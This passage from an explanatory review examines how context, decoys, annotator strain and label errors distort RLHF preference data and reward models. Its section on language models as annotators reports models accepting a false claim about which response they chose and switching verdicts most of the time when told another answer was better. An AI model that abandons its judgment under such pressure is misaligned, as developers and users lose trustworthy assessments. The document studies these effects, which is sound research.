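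Participants noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs. For example, one participant chose an explanation of why people associate Lucifer with Venus. The next page instead showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most participants didn't adopt the substitute so clearly. Their reasons matched the substitute in 42 of the 200 cases and their original choice in 69. In 71 cases, they were too vague to match either. Some people may have remembered the reasons for their original choice without rereading the response on the page, or may have noticed something odd and said nothing.

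Missing a swap doesn't show that the original choice depended on context. An annotator who would always choose A over B, whatever the order and whatever else was in the set, will still miss the swap if she skims the next page. Another annotator could notice every swap and still be susceptible to decoys. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the responses and the developer records the original choice, so this kind of inattention doesn't put a false label in the data.

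The result matters more for developers who ask annotators to explain their choices as a check on quality. Wu cites an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. An annotator influenced by a decoy might sincerely explain a choice without mentioning the decoy. Asking for reasons could also strengthen the decoy's effect, as warning people that they would have to justify their choices did in Simonson's experiment.

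Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels on 56.1 percent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. When Anthropic built the dataset, its researchers agreed with the annotators about 63 percent of the time. Wu used only short responses, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They also don't measure whether researchers are less susceptible to context than crowd workers, because two people can disagree about a pair even if neither would ever change their own answer.

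### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In a separate test, Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs from the same dataset after swapping some of the labels at random. The smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on new pairs when 10 percent of labels were swapped, and 4.5 points when 30 percent were. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16 percent of labels were swapped. The larger model's gap halved at about 33 percent.

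Simple arithmetic explains why accuracy falls so slowly. If a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and a developer swaps a fraction s of the labels at random, A wins a share

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s

of the comparisons. If 70 percent prefer A and 20 percent of labels are wrong, A still wins 62 percent. Random swaps bring the scores closer together, but they don't reverse the order unless more than half the labels are wrong.

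A context effect can do more damage than random labeling errors because it can push choices in one direction. Suppose 48 percent of annotators prefer A to B. Swapping 20 percent of labels at random would leave A behind, with 48.8 percent. If a decoy moved 5 in every 100 annotators from B to A, A would win with 53 percent.

Wu's test of targeted label swaps comes closer to the errors that decoys would cause. Reversing the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Decoys should also affect close pairs most, but they would probably change only some of the choices. The test therefore shows which errors do the most harm, but not how often annotators make them.

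Developers might not notice the harm from corrupted labels. Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, then judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the training labels were swapped, the picks were no better than random choices. Yet the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

### Training annotators and rewording the question

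Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately changed the preferences that people reported. Their participants compared short journeys by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted a point, a coin added a point, and reaching the goal added 50. People can compare these journeys by the points earned so far or by the quality of the decisions. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal might have more points even though its decisions were worse.

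Algorithms that learn from people's preferences assume that people choose by a particular standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to make people's choices fit that assumption: showing them the relevant totals, training them to apply the standard, and rewording the question. The first two brought choices close to the intended standard. Rewording also helped, but its effect was significant only for some standards and settings. In a follow-up, people had to apply their training to a new task, and their choices no longer fitted one of the standards. The researchers suspect that applying the training to a new task was too tiring.

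The value of each journey stayed the same throughout, so the changes came from the training and the interface. They weren't necessarily mistakes, because judging which vehicle earned more points is different from judging which made better decisions. Annotators face a similar ambiguity when asked which of two responses is more "helpful", since one person may look for information and another for reassurance.

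The experiment also shows that annotators can learn to apply a standard, which is one part of expertise. It doesn't show whether this would protect them from decoys. A clear standard might keep their attention on the difference between A and B, but it might also make it easier to see that A is better than its flawed copy.

People may also change their answers when they know how the answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment because they believed they were training a system and wanted it to learn certain norms.

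### Annotators under strain

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators' preferences may shift with their emotional state. For example, someone who has spent hours reading prompts about abuse or suicide might come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical help. This would be a kind of order effect, because earlier prompts would change how the person judges later ones.

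Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on whether this happens. Most of the evidence of psychological strain they cite comes from content moderators, and they acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. They calculate what such a shift would do and propose a way to detect it.

Suppose a fraction f of labels come from annotators under strain, whose probability of choosing the comforting response is higher by δ. This raises the overall share choosing it by fδ. If f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model scores the comforting response higher by ln(53/47), or 0.12. Tuning then multiplies the odds that the language model writes it by e^(0.12k), where k is again the weight on the scores relative to the penalty for change. This factor is 1.1 if k is 1 and 3.3 if k is 10. The same calculation works for decoys if f is the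 fraction of labels from sets with a decoy and δ is the resulting shift.

Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift. It may also add little precision, because annotators who share an employer and a workload may make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent people.

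They would look for the shift by checking whether preferences change during a session or as the share of distressing prompts rises, controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. They would count stable preferences as evidence against their hypothesis. Their most direct prediction is that annotators' preference for validating responses grows as they see more distressing prompts. Only the companies have the records needed to test this.

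Even with those records, an audit could mistake a change in the work for a change in the annotators. A developer could avoid this by randomly assigning annotators to judge the same comparisons either before or after the distressing material.

### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators, and researchers have tested these models for decoy effects. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave models choices like those in Huber, Payne and Puto's experiment. The options were phones, cars, properties or brands of frying pan, each with a price and a quality rating. The table shows the change in the target's share, in percentage points, when the set included a decoy.

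| Model | Tuning | Target is the expensive option | Target is the cheap option |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | None | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −2 | 8 |
| T5 | None | 2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −18 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instructions | 24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | Includes human feedback | 38 | 5 |

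(Itzhak and colleagues included an example question in GPT-4's prompt, but not in the others.)

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning a model on instructions or human feedback introduces or strengthens such biases. The evidence on decoys is mixed. The largest gains all came from tuned models and violate regularity, but half of the tuned models' results were negative, and no model showed a large gain for both targets.

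Some of the negative results aren't repulsion effects. DaVinci nearly always picked the last option, whatever it was. Itzhak and colleagues used every possible order, so the target came last in half of the two-option sets and a third of the three-option sets. If a model always picked the last option, the target's share would therefore fall by 17 percentage points when the decoy was added. Flan-T5 chose the expensive option almost every time without a decoy, so that option's share had almost no room to rise.

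These results also don't show that the models learned the effect from susceptible annotators. Flan-T5 and Mistral 7B Instruct showed gains of 20 and 24 points after tuning on instructions alone. They might have learned the effect from text about shopping or from the example questions and answers used in tuning.

The models are now old, and they chose between products described by numbers, the format in which people show the attraction effect most reliably. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tests choices between job candidates. Xu and colleagues' test with GPT-4 as the annotator comes closer to testing the effect on written responses, but the instructions told GPT-4 which kind of answer to prefer, and none of the options was a deliberately flawed copy of another.

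In 2026, Wu tested 15 newer models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a version of the swap experiment. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The next message calmly thanked the model for choosing the response it had rejected and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent.

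Their own written reasons seem to have helped some models detect the error. When Wu had the models state only their choice at first, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 51.7 percent of the time, up from 1.5 percent, and three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it. Six models almost always detected the error with or without their reasons, perhaps because they could compare the two responses again.

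Disagreement had a much stronger effect. In another condition, the message correctly identified the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched to the other response 91.4 percent of the time. The wording changed the verdict even though the responses stayed the same, although another person's opinion can be a legitimate reason to reconsider. This result suggests that developers should keep other people's verdicts out of prompts for models acting as annotators. It doesn't show how these models would respond to a decoy.

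### An experiment that would settle the question

To test human annotators directly, an experimenter could write two good answers to each of many prompts, for example a detailed answer A and a concise answer B. A separate group of annotators would help select prompts where the choice between A and B is close. The experimenter would then randomly assign annotators to one of four sets for each prompt.

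| Responses in the set | What the set would show |
|---|---|
| A and B | How many people choose each without a third response |
| A, B and a flawed copy of A | Whether the copy draws people towards A or away from it |
| A, B and a flawed copy of B | Whether the same happens with B |
| A, B and an equally good rewording of A | How far similar answers split the votes |

Each flawed copy would contain one obvious error, such as a wrong date. If A's share of all choices were higher when its flawed copy was included than when annotators saw only A and B, they would be violating regularity, which vote splitting can't explain. If A lost votes to B, this would suggest a repulsion effect.

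An error in the copy could be evidence about A, so the experimenter should give everyone the relevant facts beforehand and tell them that some responses contain errors added on purpose.

The responses should appear in random order. The experimenter could then also measure order effects by comparing how often people choose A when it comes first and when it comes last. To limit carry-over, each person should see only one set per prompt in a session.

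Some annotators should judge the same set twice, because people sometimes change their answers even when the options stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend putting at least 20 other items between repeats, or waiting one to two weeks in a more thorough study. Suppose 15 percent of people switch between A and B when they see the same pair again, and 22 percent switch when the second set includes a flawed copy of A. The 7-point difference is a better estimate of the copy's influence than the 22 percent. The experimenter should also check whether more people switch towards A than away from it.

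An experiment would need about 1,600 independent choices for each type of set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent. One person's choices aren't fully independent, however. If each annotator made 20 choices for each type of set, and an annotator's choices had a correlation of 0.05 with each other, the experiment would need nearly twice as many choices, or about 160 people per type of set. Developers already collect labels on a much larger scale.

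Testing whether expertise protects against the effect would be harder. An experiment could compare crowd workers with doctors on medical questions, using pairs that each group finds difficult so that clear preferences don't hide the effect. Detecting the difference between a 5-point effect among crowd workers and no effect among doctors would take about twice as many choices per group for each type of set. That would require about 600 doctors if different doctors judged the pairs and the decoy sets, or fewer if each doctor judged both.

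Comparing doctors with crowd workers would test the effect of medical knowledge, but not of annotation practice or awareness of decoys. To test those, the experimenter could randomly assign some people in both groups to practice annotating with feedback and others to learn about decoys.

The experimenter could then train one reward model on choices from the pairs and another on choices from the sets with a flawed copy of A. If the second model scored A higher relative to B, the decoy would have affected the reward model. To distinguish this effect from vote splitting, the experimenter could train a third model on the sets with an equally good copy of A.

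The same materials would work for testing language models, at much lower cost. A model can judge each version of a set in a separate conversation, without remembering its earlier answers, so the experimenter could compare the same model's choices with and without the decoy.
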